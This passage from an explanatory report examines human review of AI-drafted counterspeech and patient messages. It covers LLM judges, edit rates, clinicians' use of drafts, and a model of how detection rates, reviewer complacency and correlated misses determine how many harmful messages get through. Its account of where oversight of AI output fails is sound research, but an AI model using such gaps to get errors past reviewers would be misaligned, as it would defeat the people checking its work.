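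Many newer systems combine the two approaches by retrieving examples and having a model use them to write something new. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) built *ParsCN*, a collection of Persian counterspeech, partly in this way. They began with 600 pairs that people had written or translated. For each new hateful message, software represented the text's meaning as a list of numbers and found the ten most similar messages in the collection. People picked the best of these examples to include in a prompt for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen3.

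The models wrote 500 replies, and annotators read every one and corrected it where necessary. Two experts gave the models' replies average scores of 4.11 to 4.15 out of 5 for relevance and 4.56 to 4.74 for tone. Human-written replies scored slightly higher, at 4.23 and 4.79. The models' scores may partly reflect the annotators' corrections.

Examples show the model what a good reply looks like, but they don't supply the facts for a new one. The annotators checked language, cultural fit, length and type of argument but did not check facts separately, even though correcting misinformation was one of the approaches the models could take. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) describes a system that retrieves facts instead. This addresses the gap but makes the reply depend on the source, so an outdated article can lead to a reply that is confident and polite but wrong.

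### Using a second model to correct or judge drafts

Fanton and colleagues kept the original and corrected versions of each draft. In a 2022 study, Tekiroğlu and colleagues used these pairs to train another copy of GPT-2 as an automatic editor, an idea borrowed from machine translation. Two annotators then compared drafts from the best system with the edited versions. They preferred the edited version in 37 per cent of cases and the original in 19 per cent, and had no preference in 44 per cent. For the older drafts from Fanton and colleagues' dataset, the figures were 26, 14 and 60 per cent.

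The editor clearly improved drafts more often than it made them worse. But the test used the 50 drafts that the editor had changed most, and the editor left many others unchanged, so the average benefit was probably smaller.

An editor of this kind also learns the wording of corrections but not how the reviewer knew what to correct. One GPT-2 draft mentioned a rise in hate crimes and then described them as "down to 28 percent". The reviewer changed this to say that hate crimes against queer people had almost doubled. A model can learn from this example that figures sometimes need changing, but it has no way to find the right figure for the next draft. Systems such as the one in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* now refine drafts within a longer chain of model steps, and they need a source of facts for the same reason.

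A second model can also score drafts and hold back the bad ones before a person sees them. Early results looked good. In *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (2024), Jones, Mo and colleagues had three systems answer 180 hateful messages, and compared models' scores for the replies with crowd workers' scores. The best model's scores correlated with the workers' at 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Older measures that count shared words had correlations near zero.

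Models did much worse in a tougher test in November 2026. For *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin asked 12 models whether human-written replies were usable without editing, which is close to the judgment needed for pre-filtering, and compared their answers with those of experts. When the models scored replies one at a time, none agreed with the experts more than random scoring could have by chance. Four models gave every reply the lowest possible score under almost every set of instructions, so filtering by those scores would have rejected every reply.

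Asking several models for a second opinion may not help. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, OLMo 2 32B's agreement with the experts on this question never rose above 0.04, but its agreement with another model reached 0.75. The models evidently shared a standard that differed from the experts'.

The material is one likely reason the two studies differ so much. Jones and colleagues mixed replies from ChatGPT with those of a much weaker older model, so a judge could do well just by noticing which replies were clumsy. When they looked at ChatGPT's replies alone, the workers' scores varied too little for a meaningful comparison. A filter now has to tell one fluent reply from another, which is harder. The 12 models in the 2026 study were all well over a year old when it appeared, and all have public weights, so the strongest current models may judge better.

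### How much of this still applies

Reviewers of GPT-2's output could leave at most about one pair in nine unedited. Martone and colleagues found around 40 per cent of GPT-4o mini's replies adequate as they stood. The two groups of reviewers worked to different standards, but the share of text usable without edits has clearly risen. Outright abuse has also become rare in the few measurements that exist. In *ParsCN*, an automatic classifier found very little toxicity in the models' replies, especially those from Gemini and Claude.

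Nobody appears to have measured how often today's strongest models write counterspeech that would do harm if sent. Studies mostly report which system people prefer. In *Counter with Evidence!* (2026), for example, 30 annotators preferred a new evidence-based system to a specially trained Llama model in 86 to 93 per cent of comparisons, depending on the criterion. But the preferred reply can still contain a false claim.

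Any measured rate would also need a human baseline. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin used judgements from experts, who gave half of the human-written replies (693 of 1,386) the lowest score for being usable without editing, and only 151 the highest. A model that got the lowest score on half of its drafts would therefore do no worse on that score than the people who wrote those replies.

The worst problem of the 2020 pipeline, having to discard most of the machine's output, has therefore largely gone, and so has most of the reason for a human pre-filter. The tendency towards vague replies is harder to remove, because it comes from how people and classifiers choose and would affect good drafts as well as bad ones. Vocabulary is no longer the problem. GPT-4o's replies in *ParsCN* had slightly more varied vocabulary than the human ones, although that measure tends to favour smaller collections. But a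 reply can avoid stock phrases and still not address the post it answers.

Giving the model more information about the post doesn't reliably solve this. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* tested 36 set-ups of an older Llama model. Adding the preceding conversation and the user's earlier comments to the prompt helped, but people rated the replies worse when they were tailored in several other ways. The paper also cites a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which generic warnings reduced hateful posting, while replies tailored to the post could increase toxicity, so a vague reply may be better for some purposes.

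If an operator wants a more specific reply than "This is not true", which contains nothing to look up, the reviewer has to check the facts in it. A reply with two dates and a percentage contains three things that could be wrong, and none of the pre-filters described here was built to catch a false date in a polite sentence.

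## Choosing, editing and rejecting drafts

An operator can send, change or discard a draft, or restate an argument from it in her own words. Most software records restating as either heavy editing or a rejection. Researchers usually measure how many drafts people use, how much text they change and how long they take. These figures can support different conclusions, so it helps to know what each one includes.

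### What an edit rate measures

The edit rate, HTER, is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the final text. Each word that a person adds, deletes or replaces counts as one edit, and so does moving a whole phrase. Suppose a tool offers this 20-word draft to the operator answering the message about Muslims: "The world would be much darker without Muslims. Half of our surgeons are Muslim, and they save lives every day." She changes "much darker" to "far poorer" and "save lives every day" to "treat patients every night". These five edits give an HTER of 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25, but they leave the invented figure about surgeons in place. If she had only changed "Half" to "Many", the reply would be much safer and the HTER would be 0.05.

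Translators have a rule of thumb for when editing a draft takes about as much work as writing it again, which Chung and colleagues credit to a 2013 study by Turchi, Negri and Federico. For a 20-word reply, the limit is eight edits (an HTER of 0.4), because the operator also has to read the draft, work out what is wrong with it and fit new words around the old ones.

The rule can mislead in both directions when the text isn't a translation. If a tool writes 30 words and the operator cuts a ten-word closing sentence, the HTER is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, even though the cut takes only a few seconds. Changing "Half" to "Many" barely raises the HTER, but she may have spent ten minutes looking for the real figure.

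### Faster for NGO operators, slower for ten volunteers

Chung and colleagues tested their platform with 112 operators (19 in the UK, 42 in France and 51 in Italy). They randomly assigned 62 to a version that retrieved four stored replies as suggestions for each hateful message, and 50 to a version without suggestions. Operators saved 999 modified suggestions and wrote 335 new replies, so about three-quarters of these replies started from a suggestion.

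| Average minutes per reply | UK | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided writing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Changing a suggestion | 4.95 | 2.13 | 4.30 |
| Writing a new reply after seeing suggestions | 4.21 | 3.62 | 4.98 |

Even operators who rejected all four suggestions took only about half as long as people writing unaided. Chung and colleagues conclude that the suggestions helped mainly by supplying hints and arguments, and less by saving typing. This is plausible because the eight minutes of unaided writing could include searching the web and working out an argument. Another possible explanation is that operators chose to write their own replies when they already knew what to say. The British group, who had more training and included some professionals, were slightly faster when they ignored the suggestions' wording.

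The average HTER was above 0.4 in all three languages. By the translators' rule, writing new replies would have taken the operators no more effort than editing the suggestions. But Chung and colleagues had told them to paraphrase the suggestions so that the same replies wouldn't keep appearing online, and this raised the HTER however good the suggestions were.

The size of the time saving is also uncertain. Chung and colleagues estimated the unaided time in a separate session in each country, dividing the total time by the number of replies, so the comparison lacks the full benefit of random assignment. An earlier project with NGO operators produced a similar figure, which makes eight minutes more believable.

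Schmidt and Koch expected their browser tool to save time too, but it raised the average from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes per reply and slowed nine of the ten participants. Participants typed in their own ideas and compared three candidate replies, and they also had to say whether they belonged to the group under attack and choose a style and length. They were answering the same messages for the second time, which should have made them faster, but they were also still learning to use the tool.

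The two results are compatible because the two groups worked so differently without help. With a tool, both took roughly the same time, between two and five minutes for the operators and just under four for Schmidt and Koch's participants. The suggestions saved the operators several minutes of research and planning. Seven of Schmidt and Koch's ten participants had never written counterspeech before, and without the tool they took 2.52 minutes, which leaves little time for research. The tool mostly offered them wording, and some asked for more help with factual arguments. It therefore saved them little work and gave them three texts to read.

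The extra time may have led to better replies. When participants rated one another's replies, the average empathy score rose from 3.11 to 3.98 out of 5, the largest improvement on any of the five criteria. But agreement between raters was low, ranging from −0.019 to 0.314 depending on the criterion and the group of raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The tool's built-in preference for empathy also overrode the user's own wishes, so a rise in empathy would be expected. "I do not like these textbook phrases," said one participant, who objected to telling an attacker that they understood the attacker's point of view. Participants who asked for sarcasm or a sharper judgement often didn't get it, and all five interviewees wanted a wider range of styles. The tool made four participants more willing to post their replies under their own names and two less willing, and had no effect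 on the other four.

### Editing a draft or telling the model what to change

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a better-controlled comparison. Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch and another edited a draft from GPT-4o. A third could change the draft only by typing instructions for the model, such as "remove the first sentence". The order of the methods varied between doctors, and other doctors rated the answers without knowing which method their colleagues had used.

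| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The doctors were almost twice as fast overall with drafts to edit as when writing answers themselves, because they left some drafts unchanged. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each of those. When they edited a draft, they took 50 seconds, about as long as writing an answer from scratch. The drafts that needed changes may have been answers to harder questions, which would make this comparison slightly unfair to editing.

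The doctors' own answers were about a quarter as long as the others. A draft let them send a much fuller answer in less time, and the raters judged the answers based on drafts to be more accurate, more complete and less likely to do harm. But no patients rated the answers, and the doctors thought that patients preferred short ones. One said that if a patient asked about swimming after surgery, he would just say no, whereas the model would write a long answer to the same effect.

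Deletions were the most common change. Sharma and colleagues counted 63, along with 43 additions, 27 corrections and nine rewordings. Some corrections were important. One draft wrongly told patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during the operation, and two doctors independently corrected this. Another draft called for six hours without food, which suits a general anaesthetic. Cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic, and one of the doctors said two hours are enough for that. Other edits adapted the text to India, for example by changing dollars to rupees.

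Doctors who strongly disagreed with an editable draft usually deleted it and started again. Those who could only give instructions sometimes typed a whole new answer as an instruction. They needed 2.6 instructions on average for each draft they changed, and up to seven. In five cases the model made the wrong change, such as deleting the second sentence when the doctor had asked it to remove the third. But it also tidied the grammar and fitted new sentences into the text, while direct editing left nine answers with clumsy phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation. The doctors found giving instructions the least demanding of the three methods, even though it took longer than editing. Three who had worked on their phones for one session particularly preferred giving instructions, because moving a cursor on a small screen is awkward.

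Doctors sometimes leave a draft unchanged even when they don't agree with it. One participant normally told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair in the bath, but he accepted a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong".

### How far drafts are from what a doctor would write

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) at Dartmouth College in the United States tried to estimate editing work on a larger scale. They collected 146,000 conversations in which a clinician had answered a patient's message through a hospital website, set aside 144,000 as training data, and evaluated drafts on 700 messages. A model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently and looked for sentences in the reply that the draft already covered, so the estimate did not come from clinicians editing the drafts.

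This gives two figures. Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains. Seegmiller and colleagues combine them into a single score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best commercial set-up was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that explained what clinicians' replies usually contain. It had a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and an average F1 of 0.26. A much smaller model that the researchers trained themselves reached an average F1 of 0.25. They conclude that drafts like these would reduce clinicians' edits by 25 to 26 per cent.

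To see what that percentage means, suppose a doctor would write ten sentences and the draft has 20, four of which match hers. Precision is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.20, recall is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40, and F1 is about 0.27. To turn the draft into her own reply, she deletes 16 sentences and writes six, which makes 22 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing all ten sentences herself would take 30, so she saves 27 per cent of the changes. But a doctor who starts with an empty box has nothing to delete. Compared with her, the doctor with the draft writes four fewer sentences but has to find those four among 16 she doesn't want.

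When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the F1 was only 0.24, so a colleague's reply would be hardly more useful than an AI draft. Two competent doctors often say different things, so a low score doesn't show that a draft is bad. The result also suggests that a more capable model won't score much higher unless it learns how a particular doctor writes.

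Doctors approve a lot of text that they wouldn't have written. In Sharma and colleagues' study, participants left most drafts unchanged, although the drafts were far longer than the answers they wrote themselves. The Dartmouth estimate is for a doctor who insists on her own reply, so it probably overstates how much most doctors would edit.

Some drafts differed from clinicians' replies in substance as well as style. About 36 per cent of clinicians' replies asked about symptoms and 30 per cent asked about medication, compared with 2 and 5 per cent of drafts from small models with a basic prompt. The drafts much more often explained what was wrong (89 per cent, against 34 per cent of clinicians' replies) and recommended treatment (82 against 19). Asking the patient a question would often have been better. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a news article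 about the study, describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant, a question that editing the draft's wording would not have produced.

The article also warns that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves. That is plausible, but the study didn't time anybody. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if clinicians change less than 30 per cent of it, and thinks that changing 75 per cent may take more time and energy than writing from scratch. His colleagues tell him that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

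### How often clinicians use the drafts they get

Hospitals have offered clinicians AI-drafted replies to patient messages since 2023, mostly through medical record software from Epic. The clinician sees the patient's message with a draft and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians in live trials used no more than 20 per cent of drafts on average. It also cites a study by Afshar and colleagues in which clinicians used only 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing.

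Most of these figures count clicks, which may reveal little about how much of a draft was used. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies by 100 physicians at a Dutch teaching hospital. The physicians started with the draft in 58 per cent of cases, well above the usual rate. But in more than half of those cases, less than 10 per cent of the words in the final message matched the draft. Physicians kept a meaningful part of the draft in 227 replies, about a quarter of the total.

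Drafts can go unused for reasons other than their quality. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals in New York who used 19.4 per cent of their drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that got no response. Those drafts saved no writing and gave staff more to review. Better prompts raised use from 12 to 20 per cent.

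How often clinicians use drafts also depends on their job. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. Pharmacists in primary care used 44 per cent of the drafts available, while physicians and similar staff in the same clinics used 15 per cent. In Colorado, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) found that 11 of 12 nurses thought drafts helped them reply faster, but only 20 of 43 physicians and other senior clinicians did. English and colleagues suggest that physicians may receive more complicated messages, which are harder for a model to answer.

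Clinicians seem to turn down the worse drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), clinicians used 132 of 1,570 drafts. An automatic checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they didn't use, so rejecting drafts removed many mistakes but not all.

These rates are very different from those in Sharma and colleagues' study, where doctors left about three-quarters of editable drafts unchanged. That study used standard cataract questions that didn't depend on a particular patient's history, so a general answer was often good enough. The draft was also already in the text box, so keeping it took no effort. A hospital clinician has to click to use a draft and may know something about the patient that the model doesn't.

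Most of the hospital figures also come from GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians compare Epic's drafts with replies from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in set-ups managed by the hospital. On a four-point scale, the clinicians rated the editing effort at 2.38 for Epic's drafts and at 1.46 and 1.41 for the other two. Clinicians would probably use drafts like those from GPT-4.1 and Gemini more often, though the study covered only 51 selected messages and did not time the editing.

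### When a draft saves effort and when it only moves it

In the Dutch time logs, physicians who kept a meaningful part of the draft spent more time reading and less time writing than those who started with a blank reply. They typically took 53 seconds between opening the message and starting the reply, compared with 34, and then spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88. The total time was almost the same, at 153 seconds for those who kept the draft and 157 for those who started with a blank reply. Physicians who started with the draft and then replaced nearly all of it typically took 171 seconds in total.

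In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) gave 52 physicians in San Diego access to AI drafts of replies to patients, half of them three weeks later than the rest, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had none. Access to drafts increased reading time by about 22 per cent and made replies 18 per cent longer, with no significant change in the time spent replying. In one case the physician kept the draft's remarks about the patient's holiday but rewrote much of the advice on medication and laboratory tests.

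Some results are more favourable. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message in New York, but warns that the mental burden of reviewing drafts may cancel it out. The type of text may matter too. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a randomised trial in Kyoto in which 17 physicians wrote documents about simulated patients. Compared with those who wrote from scratch, those who edited drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance, but took longer over referrals.

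Even a draft that needs hardly any editing may save no time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 drafts of reports about patients. They changed an estimated 8.3 per cent of the content, far too little for rewriting to be quicker, but reported no significant time saving. They were responsible for the whole report, so they had to check the sentences they kept as carefully as the ones they changed, and an edit rate doesn't measure that work.

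Shifting effort from writing to reading can still be worthwhile if reading is less tiring. At Stanford, time spent on messages didn't change significantly, but the clinicians' average score for task load fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and they reported less exhaustion. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group, so the drafts may not account for all of the improvement. Doctors in Sharma and colleagues' study said they worried about forgetting something when they wrote from scratch, which is a plausible reason for the relief.

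A draft is most likely to save effort when it contains something the writer would otherwise have to look for, like the arguments in the NGO platform's suggestions, or when she can quickly tell that it is good enough. It helps least when she already knows what to say and can say it briefly. A doctor answering a question about swimming can type "no, not for the first month" faster than she can read a drafted paragraph. If every sentence contains a claim she has to verify, she types less but has to check the whole draft.

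Time saved is therefore ambiguous evidence that a tool helps. The quickest way to deal with the draft about surgeons is to send it without looking up the figure, which would count as a success in a study that measured only time.

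## The arithmetic of human review

A more direct measure of safety than time saved is the number of harmful messages that go out. With human review, it depends on four quantities:

- V, the number of messages
- p, the share of drafts that are harmful
- d, the detection rate, or share of harmful drafts that the reviewer catches
- e, the share of sound drafts that she spoils by editing, for example by replacing a correct date with a wrong one

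Of V drafts, V × p are harmful, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of them. The other V × (1 − p) are sound, and she turns a share e of them into harmful messages. Adding the two groups gives:

Harmful messages sent = V × [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)e]

When the AI sends messages autonomously, no reviewer catches harmful drafts or makes harmless ones harmful, so the number of harmful messages sent is V × p. When the person writes without AI, it is V × b, where b is the share of the person's own messages that are harmful.

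*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) starts from the same reasoning in a theory of how to pay reviewers. In its model, the final text is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it, which amounts to setting e to zero.

### How much a reviewer has to catch

If e is zero, review beats autonomous sending whenever d is above zero. This is a very low bar, since a reviewer who catches one harmful draft in a hundred clears it. To beat unaided writing, p(1 − d) has to be smaller than b, which means:

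d > 1 − b/p

Suppose an organisation sends 1,000 messages, 7 per cent of the AI drafts are harmful, the reviewer catches 30 per cent of those, and 2 per cent of the messages she writes herself would have been harmful. These figures are illustrative, although 7 per cent is close to the share of GPT-4 drafts that cancer doctors in 2023 thought could cause severe harm, as reported in *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024).

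When the AI sends messages on its own, 70 harmful ones go out. The reviewer catches 21, leaving 49, but she would have sent only 20 if she had written everything herself. To match that, she has to catch 50 of the 70, a detection rate of 71 per cent. Some reviewers may manage that. *For the record*, a review of voice software for clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people checked the text, which implies a detection rate of about 88 per cent if they added no errors of their own.

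Organisations often adopt these tools to send more messages. If the tool doubles the volume to 2,000 messages, 140 drafts are harmful, and the reviewer has to catch 120 of them (86 per cent) to keep the number of harmful messages sent at 20. For a tool that multiplies volume by k, the break-even detection rate is 1 − b/(kp). The following table keeps b at 2 per cent.

| Share of drafts that are harmful (p) | Break-even d, same volume | Break-even d, doubled volume |
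|---|---|---|
| 7% | 71% | 86% |
| 4% | 50% | 75% |
| 3% | 33% | 67% |
| 2% | 0% | 50% |
| 1% | None needed | 0% |

The result is just as sensitive to b, the share of a person's own messages that are harmful. If p is 7 per cent and only 0.5 per cent of a careful operator's own messages are harmful, she has to catch 93 per cent of the harmful drafts to do no worse with the tool than without it. An angry bystander who would have been abusive half the time sends fewer harmful messages with the tool even if he never reads the drafts.

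### What better models change

Now suppose that a better model reduces p to 1 per cent, and that the reviewer, who hardly ever sees a bad draft, pays so little attention that she catches only 10 per cent of them. Out of 1,000 messages, nine are harmful, compared with the 20 she would have sent unaided and the 49 she let through when she caught 30 per cent of bad drafts from the weaker model. Once p is below b, even sending the drafts unread results in fewer harmful messages than writing unaided.

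However, she now reads 1,000 drafts to stop one harmful message. This takes about 11 hours at 40 seconds a draft, which is roughly what operators needed in the 2020 pipeline. When p was 7 per cent and d was 30 per cent, she stopped 21 harmful messages in the same time.

Paying a reviewer to concentrate also becomes more expensive as p, the share of drafts that are harmful, falls. Suppose she earns a bonus for every correct message, careful checking would catch half of the harmful drafts, and she needs at least 20 pence to make checking a draft worth the effort. Checking raises the chance of a correct message by only p × 0.5, because most drafts are correct anyway. The bonus therefore has to exceed £5.71 when p is 7 per cent and £40 when p is 1 per cent, and her employer has to pay it on almost every message. Yin and colleagues prove that under simple bonuses like this one, a reviewer's expected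 pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes may slow the growth, but if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

Their proof assumes reviewers who weigh only money against effort, but many nurses and NGO operators have other reasons to be careful. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which describes earlier research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on the same problem, warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. It adds that a company might rationally prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged.

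If the aim is to reduce the number of harmful messages, that choice makes sense only within limits. If e is zero, the share of harmful messages can never exceed p, however careless the reviewer becomes. In the original example, 4.9 per cent of reviewed messages were harmful, so any model with p below 4.9 per cent gives a lower share even if nobody reads its drafts. But the number can still rise if the organisation sends more messages. If p falls to 3 per cent, the reviewer stops reading and the organisation sends 2,000 messages, 60 of them will be harmful, compared with 49 before.

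Qi and Wang (2026) analyse this kind of response mathematically in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, a worker divides limited capacity between doing each project well and taking on more projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves the total result, even though she spends less effort on each project. If she overestimates it, she can withdraw so much effort that, over some range of AI ability, a better AI makes the total result worse. Underestimating the AI only slows the improvement. The result is theoretical, so an organisation can't use it to work out how far its own reviewers misjudge the software.

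### When editing does more harm than good

Setting e to zero becomes less realistic as drafts improve, because the reviewer has fewer harmful drafts to fix and more sound ones to spoil. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this sort of monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among many harmless cues. The paper is mainly about noticing problems, but signal detection also involves false alarms. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious changes more harmful drafts but also more sound ones.

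Most unnecessary changes are harmless. If she alters 20 per cent of sound drafts and 2 per cent of those alterations introduce a harmful mistake, e is 0.4 per cent. In the original example, this adds about four harmful messages to the 49. With the better model and the inattentive reviewer, it adds four to the nine, making 13, compared with ten if every draft were sent unread. In general, review lets out fewer harmful messages than autonomous sending only if d exceeds e(1 − p)/p. With e at 0.4 per cent, the reviewer has to catch about 5 per cent of harmful drafts when p is 7 per cent, but about 40 per cent when p is 1 per cent.

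People sometimes make a good machine answer worse. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked participants in an online experiment to judge whether statements were true, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of the probability. When the estimate was close to 0 or 100 per cent, participants were right less often than if they had simply followed it. They trusted their own information too much. Judging a statement is simpler than revising a message, so the experiment gives no value for e, but it is a good reason not to assume that e is zero.

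### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

An organisation worried about missed errors could have two people read every draft. If each misses 70 per cent of the harmful drafts and their misses are independent, both miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. Of the 70 harmful drafts in the original example, about 34 would go out, compared with 49 drafts when only one person reads them.

Independence is unlikely, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the harmful drafts contain an error that is invisible to both reviewers, such as the invented figure about surgeons when neither of them knows the real one. Each reviewer still misses 70 per cent overall, so she must miss 40 per cent of the visible errors. Both reviewers miss all the invisible errors and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the visible ones:

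0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.58

Together, the two reviewers miss 58 per cent of the harmful messages, so about 41 go out. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce the share missed to 53 per cent, but adding more would never bring it below 50 per cent.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general principle for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program independently and letting the versions vote on each result. Eckhardt and Lee gave every input its own probability of making a randomly chosen version fail. The chance that two versions both fail is the average of the squares of these probabilities, which equals the square of their average plus their variance. In the example above, the miss rate is 1 for half of the errors and 0.4 for the rest, so the average is 0.7,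 the variance is 0.09, and the chance that both reviewers miss an error is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard, and putting two reviewers in separate rooms doesn't make all errors equally hard to catch.

Medical text probably contains many errors that are hard for reviewers to catch. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on questions that general doctors had put to specialists, and more than 80 per cent of the potentially severe errors were omissions. *For the record* points out that omissions are difficult because the reviewer has to recognise that something is absent. Two doctors reading the same fluent answer may both fail to notice that it never mentions an urgent test.

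A second reviewer is more useful if she has information the first didn't, such as the patient's record or the source of a statistic. Using different kinds of reviewer may help too. When Wu and colleagues had AI models review one another's advice, teams of models from different companies did better than models from a single company reviewing their own work, which suggests that the mixed teams' errors overlapped less. But adding models didn't always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

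### Sending only the risky drafts to a person

If most checks find nothing, the organisation may want to check only some of the drafts. Let r be the risk that a particular draft is harmful, H the harm it would do and c the cost of checking it, with H and c in the same units. Checking is worthwhile when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

r × d × H > c

A person should read the draft if r is above c/(dH). If editing can spoil a sound draft, the condition becomes r × d × H − (1 − r) × e × H > c.

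Suppose a check costs £1, a harmful message does £100 of damage, and d, the share of harmful drafts the reviewer catches, is 30 per cent. A check is then worth its cost only if the draft's risk of being harmful is above 3.3 per cent. If every draft carries a 7 per cent risk, the reviewer should read them all, and if every draft carries a 1 per cent risk, she should read none. Selective review is useful only if something distinguishes the riskier drafts.

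If a classifier divides the 1,000 drafts into 200 with a 25 per cent risk of being harmful and 800 with a 2.5 per cent risk, the total is again 70 harmful drafts.

| What the reviewer reads | Cost of checking | Harmful drafts caught | Harm avoided | Harmful messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 drafts | £1,000 | 21 | £2,100 | 49 |
| The 200 riskier drafts | £200 | 15 | £1,500 | 55 |

Reading the other 800 would cost £800 and prevent £600 worth of harm, so the rule is to send them unread. Six more harmful messages go out as a result, but the reviewer has four-fifths less checking to do. If she used some of the saved time to look up facts and raised her detection rate on the 200 from 30 to 42 per cent, she would catch as many harmful messages as before. Even if she caught every harmful message in the 200, the unread drafts would still contain 20, the same number as unaided writing.

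Those 800 messages are sent autonomously, which is safe only if their risk really is low. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, show why an organisation shouldn't simply trust a second model's scores. In their method, experts judge a sample of the answers that each possible cut-off score would release. A cut-off qualifies only if the experts find so few errors that the true error rate is very probably below a chosen limit. In a test on questions about financial reports, with a limit of 5 per cent, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5 to 24.17 per cent as expert judgements accumulated. About 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the error limit or released no more than 1.3 per cent of answers.

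A stricter limit on the error rate requires more checking. For a single cut-off, 59 sampled answers without an error are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent requires 299. Cho and Sun's guarantee also requires the system to stay the same after testing, so an organisation that switches to a new model has to repeat the tests. Financial questions usually have a correct answer, whereas experts on counterspeech often disagree about whether a reply is acceptable.

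Selective review may eventually add little as models improve. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the best policy was to automate the cases where GPT-4o was confident and give people the rest. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than automating everything. The Wharton article suggests that when an AI's weaknesses are predictable, people can concentrate on the tasks where it is likely to fail.

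### What the count leaves out

Counting harmful messages gives a condescending reply the same weight as a dangerous piece of medical advice. A reviewer who catches 21 condescending replies and misses the dangerous advice has the same detection rate as one who catches the advice and 20 of the replies. The rule for selective review can account for severity through H. With a £1 check and d at 30 per cent, a draft with a 1 per cent chance of doing £10,000 of harm is worth reading, because the expected saving is £30. A draft with a 20 per cent chance of doing £10 of harm isn't, because the expected saving is 60 pence. But somebody has to put a value on each kind of harm, and the most serious kinds may be too rare to estimate from a small sample.

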